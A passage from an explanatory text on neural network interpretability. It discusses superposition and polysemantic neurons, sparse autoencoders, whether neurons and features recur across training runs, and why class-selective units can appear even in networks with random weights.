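When a feature occurs alone, the network recovers it exactly, yet neither row of hidden activations corresponds to a single feature. The activation of *s*₁ is highest for A but also changes with B and C, and *s*₂ distinguishes B from C. Combining the two neurons differently would not help, because there would still be only two rows for three features.

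The drawback is that the features interfere with each other. When A and B are on together, each reduces the other's output by 0.5. When all three are on, their patterns cancel, and the hidden activations are the same as when none are on.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one, and the average squared error with superposition is about 0.00015. If the network instead had one neuron for A, one for B and none for C, the error would be 0.01, because it would never represent C. But if each feature is on in half of all inputs, superposition has the larger error, 0.56 against 0.5. So superposition works better for features that are rare and seldom occur together.

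Trained networks behave similarly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks with two hidden neurons and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite patterns. At 90%, they stored all five, with the patterns arranged in a pentagon. Neighbouring patterns in a pentagon have a positive inner product of about 0.31. A ReLU alone doesn't remove it, and the networks used negative biases to suppress it. Without the ReLU at the output, a network of this type gains nothing by storing more features than it has neurons.

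### Scarcity and accident

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share neurons and which should not. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *W*ᵢ is the feature's pattern and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. It is 1 if the pattern is at right angles to all the others, and smaller the more they interfere. For A in the example, it is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = ⅔. The three features use a capacity of 2 in total, and a layer can never offer more than its number of neurons.

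A network makes the best use of its limited capacity by giving more to whichever feature would reduce the error most. In a simplified network that Scherlis and colleagues could solve exactly, a feature whose importance exceeds a cutoff *λ* gets the full capacity of 1, and one whose importance is below 2*λ*/(*k* − 1) gets none. Features in between share capacity. Here *k* is the kurtosis, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. With *k* = 5, features share if their importance is between half the cutoff and the cutoff, and with *k* = 21, if it is between a tenth of the cutoff and the cutoff. No features share when *k* is 3 or less.

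Even if the most important features each have a capacity of 1, they may not be the easiest to find in a plot, because a feature with that capacity does not always have its own neuron. Two patterns can be at right angles and still each involve both neurons, like the cat and dog patterns in the rotated linear layer. This can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed with theory and experiments that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident in a network with no shortage of neurons. Random starting weights sometimes make the same neuron respond most strongly to two features, and training can strengthen the overlap, for example because of noise in the neurons or a training penalty meant to keep the network simple. Such coincidences are common. If each of 100 features started out strongest on a randomly chosen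 neuron out of 1,000, about five pairs of features would share a neuron. An overlap causes little error if the two features rarely occur together, so training may not remove it.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks that reached the same error but differed in how many features each neuron responded to. Each network received 64 numbers, each a random mixture of 512 features, and learned to recover the features with 1,024 ReLU neurons. The researchers then drew a heatmap of each neuron's response to each feature presented alone, with neurons as rows and features as columns. In networks trained with a high learning rate (the size of each training step), most features had one neuron that responded to nothing else. With a low learning rate, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

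So a tangled plot isn't evidence of a worse network, and a clean one may be partly due to a training setting. Jermyn and colleagues also made neurons monosemantic on purpose by starting training with negative biases, and found that networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes in a trained model.

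### When every neuron takes part in every answer

Many more than two or three features can share a neuron. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, which makes 4,950 outputs. The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Only three inputs were on at a time, and the standard version had 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons.

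One might expect each neuron to specialise in a few pairs. Instead, each neuron's incoming weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, apparently at random. Take any two inputs, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on this pair. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their activations are:

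| *v*₁, *v*₂ | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. The third active input adds noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. Every neuron belongs to one of the four groups for every pair of inputs, so it contributes to all 4,950 outputs. This held even when the hidden layer had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron.

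In a plot with one column for each of the 100 inputs switched on alone, a typical neuron from this network would be active in about 75 columns, and the next neuron in a different set of about 75. A reader could not guess the mechanism from such a plot. Newgas attributes the sharing to noise, which averages out better over more neurons, and to the penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a calculation out. The result comes from a toy task with single-meaning inputs and outputs, and training began to favour other solutions when ten or more inputs were on at once. Still, the result shows that ordinary training can produce a fully shared design even when a tidy one is available.

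Language models also use the same neuron for several unrelated things, at least in their early layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched the Pythia family of models for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but in a much larger body of text they also responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". Adding up the activations of three such neurons, however, separated the phrase from nearly everything else. For example, if "social security" activates each neuron at 3 and another phrase activates one of them at 5 and the others at 0, the sums are 9 and 5. The three neurons' rows in a plot would together contain the information needed to identify the phrase, though no single row would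 show it reliably.

### The columns are the experimenter's choice

A plot of mean activation by class can also mislead because the experimenter chose the classes, and the network may have learned features that cut across them. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for every photograph taken at night and 0 for all others. If a quarter of the photographs in each class were taken at night, every cell in the neuron's row is 1, and the neuron looks useless. If 40% of the owls but only 10% of every other class were photographed at night, the row shows 1.6 for owls and 0.4 elsewhere, and the neuron looks like an owl detector.

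A feature that never occurs in the plotted data is even harder to notice. If no input contains C, the row of *s*₂ in the three-feature network is 0 for A and 0.87 for B, so *s*₂ appears to respond only to B. A per-input plot can't help with C, though it would help with the night photographs, because a reader could see which owls activate the neuron.

Labels can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that are most active for each class of a dataset. In the IMDB dataset, the classes are positive and negative film reviews, and the two sets overlap by more than 60%, which the paper treats as a high degree of polysemanticity. Chance alone would produce 30%. But both kinds of review are about films, so a neuron that responds only to the word "film" could easily be among the most active for both.

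A test can also miss a neuron's response to a rare feature because a random sample of text contains few examples of that feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that separated the titles of scientific papers from a random sample of other text almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines precision with the share of titles found. But when they counted the neuron's activations, titles accounted for less than half of them. The rest were section headings, so the neuron's feature was perhaps just broader than its label, but the score could have missed an unrelated rare feature in the same way.

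### An illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that what a neuron appears to encode can depend on the dataset. BERT is a language model that represents each word in its context. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated its neuron 221 strongly suggested that the neuron encoded something about song titles, or perhaps a particular sentence structure. In other datasets, the pattern was different. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report that it is general and reproducible in BERT.

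The illusion can arise if, for example, a neuron's activation is 5 for song titles, 3 for street addresses and 0 for anything else. In a dataset with plenty of both, the 20 sentences that activate it most are all song titles, but in a dataset with plenty of addresses and no song titles, they are all addresses. Each list looks consistent, so a reader who has seen only one has no reason to suspect that the neuron also responds to something else.

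Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, and distinguish directions that represent a concept within one dataset from those that do so globally. Searching more text of the same kind does not always reveal a neuron's other responses. Gurnee and colleagues found a polysemantic Pythia neuron for which 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were the same fragment, the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those examples would be very precise but would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

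*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses the illusion in two ways. It considers only neurons associated with predicting one particular next token, and it takes its examples from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Restricting the neurons is the better method, since a neuron's outgoing weights are the same on every dataset. Using diverse examples reduces the risk, but the paper acknowledges that researchers could still misread a neuron whose strongest activations all occur in one kind of text.

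### Random directions look meaningful too

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, beginning with a network trained on MNIST digits. The images for each neuron shared some visible property. The researchers then repeated the search with random directions, meaning random weighted sums of all the neurons in the layer, and the images for each direction also had something in common. They concluded that single neurons were no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

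The three-feature network suggests why this happens. The direction 0.6*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂ matches none of the patterns. It gives 0.6 for A, 0.39 for B and −0.99 for C. If every image contains one feature at full strength, the images at the top of the list all contain A, so the direction looks like an A detector. Nearly any other direction would also put the images of a single feature at the top. When images form groups in a layer, those at the extreme end of any direction will tend to look consistent.

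For this reason, the experiment is stronger evidence against the method of looking at top images than against neurons. Szegedy and colleagues judged the similarities by eye. Later counts by Godfrey and colleagues in ResNet-50 favoured neurons over rotated directions, but a set of similar-looking images is not enough to show that any particular neuron has that advantage.

### Neurons with a single meaning

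Readers of heatmaps hope to find neurons that each respond to one thing, and some neurons come close. Gurnee and colleagues expected a language model to reserve neurons for broad features of a text, such as its language, because these features are important and hard to store in superposition. They found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in code written in the programming language Go, or in US patent documents. One neuron responded to the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when the surrounding code was Go.

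They also tested these neurons by ablation, which means silencing them. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, silencing a single neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest, with about 524,000, the error rose by only 0.2%. So even a neuron with a clear meaning may matter little in a large model.

Image networks have similar cases. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), describes a channel in a scene classifier that responded to snow. Removing it lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. The notes also discuss a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Feucht finds it surprising that a single neuron would represent such a feature, but points out that CLIP's task requires it to connect images with high-level ideas.

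Gurnee and colleagues say that their context neurons appear to be monosemantic (to have only one meaning), but that this is extremely difficult to prove. For the French neuron, one would have to define French, then search billions of words for exceptions. That neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons do not activate on comments within code. A rare enough second meaning would not show up in random samples or averages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at the strongest activations in text where the expected feature should be absent, which is a better test than collecting more examples of French.

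### Plotting learned directions instead

If features don't line up with neurons, researchers can look for the directions they do follow and give each direction its own row. Dey, Taylor and colleagues tried this early on with standard statistical methods in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They built a bank of 28 artificial edge filters whose responses depended on three known properties: edge spacing, edge angle, and whether light came before dark. Independent component analysis recovered all three. Principal component analysis, which requires perpendicular directions, missed the angle, and two other methods found none of the properties. Dey and colleagues warned that people interpreting the results are more likely to notice a property they already expect.

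Some recent evidence suggests that activations can form an orderly pattern as a whole even when the individual values are not orderly and a heatmap of them might look like noise. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced a network's internal description of its input with one calculated from a simple equation. The equation combines a vector for each element, such as "dogs", with a vector for its position, such as "object of the sentence", and adds up the results. The networks, which included large language models, behaved much as before. By editing such a description, the researchers could also make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one.

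The most common tool for finding directions in language models is now the **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), which Melander and colleagues used on contributions. Its first half turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents. Its second half rebuilds the activations from the latents, so each latent stands for one pattern across the neurons. The SAE is trained to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping only a few latents active for any input. For the three-feature network, an SAE with three latents could learn the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each row in a heatmap of the latents would then show a single feature.

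This works well if the network has one set of features to find. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave that match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% were.

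Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its behavior well, but its nearest counterpart in the other SAE did something unrelated. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents occurred in only one. SAEs that use a ReLU and penalize the sum of the latents agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

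*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the disagreement is less of a problem. In its comparison across models and types of SAE, the latents that reappeared with other seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable latents mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. Several of them together could still describe a group of directions that other seeds also found. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional space with three perpendicular directions, while another describes the same space with a set that includes a direction at equal angles to all three. That direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the three, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count it as unshared.

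A single latent can also be misleading. A general latent for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent covers that word. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), latents become polysemantic when features often occur together, even if the features are statistically independent. For example, two independent features that are each active on 90% of inputs occur together on 81% of inputs. Readable latents also appear in untrained networks.

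An SAE changes only the rows of the plot. If C never occurs in the data used to train an SAE on the three-feature network, training would not push the SAE to learn a latent for C. It might learn only the patterns of A and B. For an input with C, both latents would then compute ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and that input's column would be blank even though *s*₁ and *s*₂ both respond.

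## Would a second training run give the same plot?

Training a sparse autoencoder with a new seed changes many of the latents it learns. The underlying network also has a seed, which set its random starting weights and the order of its training data. Training the network with another seed would almost certainly change the plot of its hidden neurons, but how much the difference matters depends on its cause. The second network may have the same neurons in a different order, spread the same information differently across its neurons, or solve the task by a different mechanism.

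### Order, spread and mechanism

Ordinary training doesn't tie a feature to a particular row number, because the starting weights of all neurons in a layer come from the same random distribution. A detector for vertical edges is as likely to develop in row 200 as in row 7. For example, two runs on XOR might both produce the difference network, but with *g*₁ and *g*₂ swapped. Row 1 would then be 0, 0, 1, 0 in one plot and 0, 1, 0, 0 in the other. Someone comparing rows by number would conclude that the first neuron had learned something else, although only the order had changed.

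Two runs can also carry the same information in different mixtures. Here are the hidden layers of two imaginary runs:

| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First run:** *a*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second run:** *b*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *b*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No neuron in the second run behaves like *a*₁, but *b*₁ − *b*₂ equals *a*₁ for all four inputs. The next layer can calculate the same things from either set of neurons.

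The sum network and the difference network differ more deeply, because each discards information that the other keeps. The sum network has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no calculation on them can reproduce *g*₁, which is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The difference network has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so *h*₁ can't be calculated from them.

The two networks give the same outputs on the four plotted inputs, but not everywhere else. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as class 1, they disagree on half of the square whose corners are the four inputs. Neither is wrong there, because XOR is defined only for zeros and ones. But anyone who used such a network on fractional inputs would get answers that depended on the seed, and a plot of the four binary inputs could not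 show the disagreement.

A second training run of a small network could realistically give a different plot. In the XOR experiment by Theiss and colleagues, only about one successful run in nine had the sum network's design, so someone who got that design on the first run would probably not have got it on the second.

### Finding a neuron's partner

To compare two runs, researchers feed both networks the same inputs and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation. For neuron *i* in one network and neuron *j* in the other, it is

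*r*ᵢⱼ = mean of (*a*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)(*a*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ), divided by *σ*ᵢ*σ*ⱼ

where *μ* is a neuron's mean activation over the inputs and *σ* its standard deviation. It is 1 if one row is a positively scaled and shifted copy of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten doesn't change it.

In the two swapped difference networks, row 1 of one network has a correlation of −0.33 with row 1 of the other and 1 with row 2, so the method finds the right partner. In the table above, the best partner for *a*₁ is *b*₁, with a correlation of only 0.71. Between the sum network and the difference network, all four correlations are 0 or −0.33, so no neuron has a partner.

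A low correlation could therefore mean either a different mixture or a different mechanism. A further test is to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of *all* the neurons in the other network. The prediction is perfect for *a*₁ but fails for *g*₁.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used two rules to match neurons between networks. The first matches each neuron with the most correlated neuron in the other network, even if that neuron already has a match. The second pairs all the neurons one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible. One-to-one pairing can understate the agreement between the networks. If one network uses six neurons to describe faces and the other uses five, the sixth must be paired with an unrelated neuron.

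### Image networks agree best in their first layers

Li and colleagues trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starts. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test images correctly. The researchers then looked for channels in the first network that had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5:

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share without a partner |
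|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The correlation threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because two neurons that just meet it share only a quarter of their variance. Most channels in the last three layers still fall below it.

The prediction test explains part of the gap. A weighted sum of about five channels in one network could predict a first-layer channel in the other fairly well, and in the second layer two to three channels were enough. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn the same small groups of directions but divide each group among their neurons in different ways. For the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of channels, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The evidence therefore supports their conclusion well for the early layers, where most channels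 had partners anyway, but much less for the layers where people look for object detectors.

They also found that the neurons' mean activations varied a lot within each network but had almost the same distribution in every network. Two heatmaps from different runs may therefore have about the same number of bright and dim rows, which is not evidence that the rows correspond.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* compared training runs of one image network at widths up to 32 times the original. Even with the neurons reordered for the best possible match, agreement between two runs hardly changed with width, although wider networks have more room for useful features. Agreement rose considerably when the second network copied its first two blocks of layers from the first and kept them fixed. Two models that grew out of the same partly trained network are therefore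 probably easier to compare row by row than two that started separately.

### The few neurons that recur in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across language models. To make agreement as likely as possible, they compared five models of the same design, trained on the same data from different seeds. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text.

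With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the other model's neurons too, and subtracted the best of these correlations from the neuron's best correlation with a single neuron. If a neuron's best partners have a mean correlation of 0.8 and the best mixtures reach 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but said that there is no principled threshold.

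In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is also a small model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The neurons that do recur are often the kind that readers of heatmaps hope to find. Most are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one rare thing. The activations of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families by what activates them:

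- a particular word or part of a word, the most common type
- a single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it (18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron)
- the previous token, for example whether it contained a comma
- the position in the text
- grammatical features such as plurals, negation and verb forms
- topics, such as medicine or places in Canada

The researchers also studied how neurons affect the output. Some neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, and others lower it. One neuron in the last layer had almost no direct effect on the ranking of possible next words, but when the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the model became less certain of its prediction. A row of activations alone would not show this effect.

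*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed these neurons through training. It counted 4.74% of neurons in GPT2-small as universal a quarter of the way through and 5.71% at three quarters. The result depends heavily on the threshold for excess correlation. At the later point, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. However, the models appear to be the same five that Gurnee and colleagues used, so the study confirms the earlier measurement but doesn't test it on new training runs. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) still cites the 1–5% range from 2024 as the direct test for language models.

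Nandan and colleagues also silenced the universal neurons, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. They report that silencing *all* the other neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this would mean that the model hardly needs about 95% of its neurons, a surprising claim that would need a separate check before anyone relied on it.

### Shared features on different neurons

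Two models may have learned the same features even if nearly all their neurons lack a partner. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) shows this in toy models that differ only in their random seed. The models shared many features but stored them in different overlapping patterns, and almost no neuron had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Comparing sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons sharply increased agreement for models with 16 or 32 neurons. It reduced agreement for models with 8 neurons, perhaps because those runs had stored few features in common.

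This is good evidence that features can agree strongly even when neurons agree weakly. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement in GPT-2 arises this way, and the features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its own random seed.

### Comparing whole layers

Another approach is to look at which inputs a layer treats as similar, rather than at individual neurons. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that an input's coordinates change from run to run, but the clusters of inputs are arranged in nearly the same way. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four language models with different seeds, using maps of how sensitive parts of each model are to individual tokens. The large-scale shapes were very similar, though some differences remain unexplained.

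Researchers can also compare layers by model stitching, in which they feed the early layers of one network into the later layers of another through a simple linear map. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that the combined networks lost little accuracy. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because stitching can also work between networks with different mechanisms. For example, the sum network's hidden layer can be stitched to the difference network's output by a map that sends *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ to the first neuron and 0 to the second, and the combined network solves XOR perfectly.

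Three participants in a research sprint tried to use the information shared between two networks' layers to measure whether the networks "do the same thing" internally. They trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit input, and another 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed bit for each of the 32 possible inputs, which requires memorising the answers. For each pair of layers, they divided the mutual information by the total information in the two layers together. The ratio is 1 if each layer's activations determine the other's.

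For the sum and difference networks, the ratio is 0.5. Each hidden layer holds 1.5 bits about the four inputs, and the two together hold 2 bits. They therefore share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, which is the XOR answer. The measure detects the difference in mechanism here because both layers discard some information about the inputs. But two layers that give every input its own pattern of activations always have a ratio of 1, whatever those patterns are.

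The team expected the memorising networks to have more in common with one another. The minimum information shared by their final layers was indeed slightly higher, but the plots were noisy. The team took this as evidence against their theory and even stronger evidence against their choice of experiment. One member noted that they had picked settings, such as when to stop training, more or less at random. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether runs converge, but it illustrates how hard it is to define "the same mechanism" measurably.

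### Do networks converge on the same features?

The **universality claim** is that different networks learn similar features and connect them in similar ways. Olah and colleagues proposed it as a speculation in 2020. In its favour, researchers have found curve detectors in several image networks, and attention heads that continue repeated sequences in many language models. A careful study of one network will apply to others if the claim is largely true. Gurnee and colleagues point out that detailed manual work on any one network is much less worthwhile if each network is different.

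Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models become more capable, even those trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, on the grounds that events in the world are not themselves a representation for models' representations to converge on.

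*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with the width of the models even when their activations are unrelated. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also raises the scores, because deeper models offer more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

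Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One score compares the similarities among all inputs, and its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A second score compares only each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

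In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the two scores differ in more than scale, since only the neighbour score ignores distances. For each model, they joined all the inputs into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links two models' trees shared. This global comparison also ignores distances, and it too showed agreement rising with capability. When they required the distances to match as well, the trend faded in both the neighbour and tree comparisons.

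Their stricter settings, however, allow very little difference in length. A link whose length differs by 10% between two models keeps 91% of its credit in the most tolerant of the three settings they highlight, but less than 0.01% in the middle one. So it is less surprising that exact distances fail to converge than that the links do converge.

These last two studies compare different models, not reruns of the same one, so they bear only indirectly on a second seed. Together with the studies of single neurons, they suggest that relations among inputs match better across networks than individual rows do. This is compatible with the universality claim, which is about features, because a feature may be a direction that runs across many neurons. But that kind of universality is little help to someone reading a heatmap of neurons.

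The hidden layers of two networks don't have to agree on which inputs are close together, either. In the sum network, the nearest neighbour of (0, 1) is (1, 0), but in the difference network (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both closer to (0, 1) than (1, 0) is. None of the four inputs has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. Networks trained on modular addition have also used different algorithms to reach correct answers.

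### Reading a plot from a single run

A reader with only one trained network can make claims about that network. If one of its neurons is active for French text, knowing this may help to predict or change the model's behaviour, even if no other run would produce the neuron. But it doesn't show that networks trained on the same task generally learn a French neuron, or that the task requires one. Beyenne's table of strokes for six nodes, for example, describes one run of the alphabet network, and another run might have produced a network that identified the letters just as well with different strokes at each node.

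Two training runs can reach nearly the same accuracy and still produce different networks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of small networks that were first trained differently and then given the same further training. At the end, their mean accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but their hidden layers still differed and they disagreed on 2.74% of predictions. The two error rates add up to only 2.91%, so if all the figures refer to the same test examples, the networks must rarely have been wrong on the same one.

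How likely a particular row is to recur depends on its layer. In the networks that Li and colleagues trained, 83% of first-layer channels had at least a loose match in another run, compared with 8% in the fourth layer. In GPT-2, a neuron that is usually silent and occasionally very active is more likely than most to recur, but the chance is still low. If 1.3% of neurons are universal, and universal neurons are ten times as likely as others to have that profile, a neuron with the profile has only about a 12% chance of being universal.

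## Can a clear pattern appear without learning, or a weak one hide what matters?

A neuron's activation pattern can reappear in a second training run without having been learned, because both runs share the same inputs and architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), which alone can produce a pattern. One way to check for this is to look at a network whose weights are still random.

### Why random weights respond to classes

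A ReLU neuron with random weights 0.7 and −0.4 and no bias has activations of 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.3 for the XOR inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its mean activation is 0.35 for class 1 and 0.15 for class 0, so its class selectivity is 0.4 before any training. In the sum network, *h*₁ looks trained but has a selectivity of 0.

XOR is actually a hard case for a random neuron, because the average input is (0.5, 0.5) in both classes. In most data the average inputs differ. Before the ReLU, the difference between a neuron's means for classes A and B is

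Σₖ *w*ₖ (mean of *x*ₖ in A − mean of *x*ₖ in B)

which is zero only if the weights happen to cancel the differences exactly. Handwritten 1s have less ink than 0s, and have it in other places, so nearly every random neuron in the first layer will respond to them differently on average. The same goes for text. A language model with random weights still gives each word its own list of numbers, so film reviews that say "superb" produce different activations from those that say "dreadful".

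These differences may be small, but whoever makes the plot can easily enlarge them. Suppose a layer has 1,000 random neurons, the inputs are ten kinds of digit, and each row of the plot shows one neuron's mean activation for each digit. Every row is highest at some digit. If the rows are grouped by that digit and each is scaled to its own range, the plot will show a neat staircase of dark blocks, whatever the weights are.

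### Number neurons and face neurons

Neuroscientists have looked for selective neurons in artificial networks, which they use as models of the brain. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported units tuned to the number of items in a picture, in a network that had only learned to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, disputed a claim of this kind, arguing that the analysis used too few images for so many neurons and could also find "number neurons" in a network with random weights. For example, if a test wrongly passes one neuron in a hundred, about 400 out of 40,000 would pass by chance.

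A group at KAIST, a South Korean university, found number neurons in untrained networks but treated them as a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, then showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021, and KAIST concluded in its summary that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the random wiring of a layered network.

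Neurons can be tuned to a number without training. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(*n* − 5), where *n* is the number of dots, and another computes ReLU(5 − *n*). A third neuron that subtracts both outputs from 5 is most active when there are exactly five dots. In a large random network, some neurons will combine rising and falling responses in roughly this way.

So both groups may be right. The tuning can be real, and for that very reason it is poor evidence that a trained network has *learned* about number. (Shuffling is also a slightly impure control, because it keeps the set of weight values that training produced and destroys only their arrangement.)

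The same group tested faces more thoroughly. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet fresh random weights 100 times. They showed the networks grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each position of each channel separately. On average, 250 of them responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

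Baek and colleagues did not correct this count for the number of units tested. If no unit responded differently to faces and other pictures, about 43 would still pass their threshold of 0.001 by chance, and only half of those would respond more to faces. Chance therefore can't explain most of the 250. The units also responded more to faces in four sets of pictures that weren't used to select them, which units selected by chance would not do.

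The units responded less to scrambled faces and to images that kept only the texture of a face, so Baek and colleagues concluded that they respond to a whole face. A simpler explanation may fit equally well. Photographs of faces share a coarse layout of light and dark, which scrambling destroys, and a random unit that happens to match this layout will prefer faces. That would also explain why units with the same weights at different positions had different preferences, and why the networks contained units selective for other objects.

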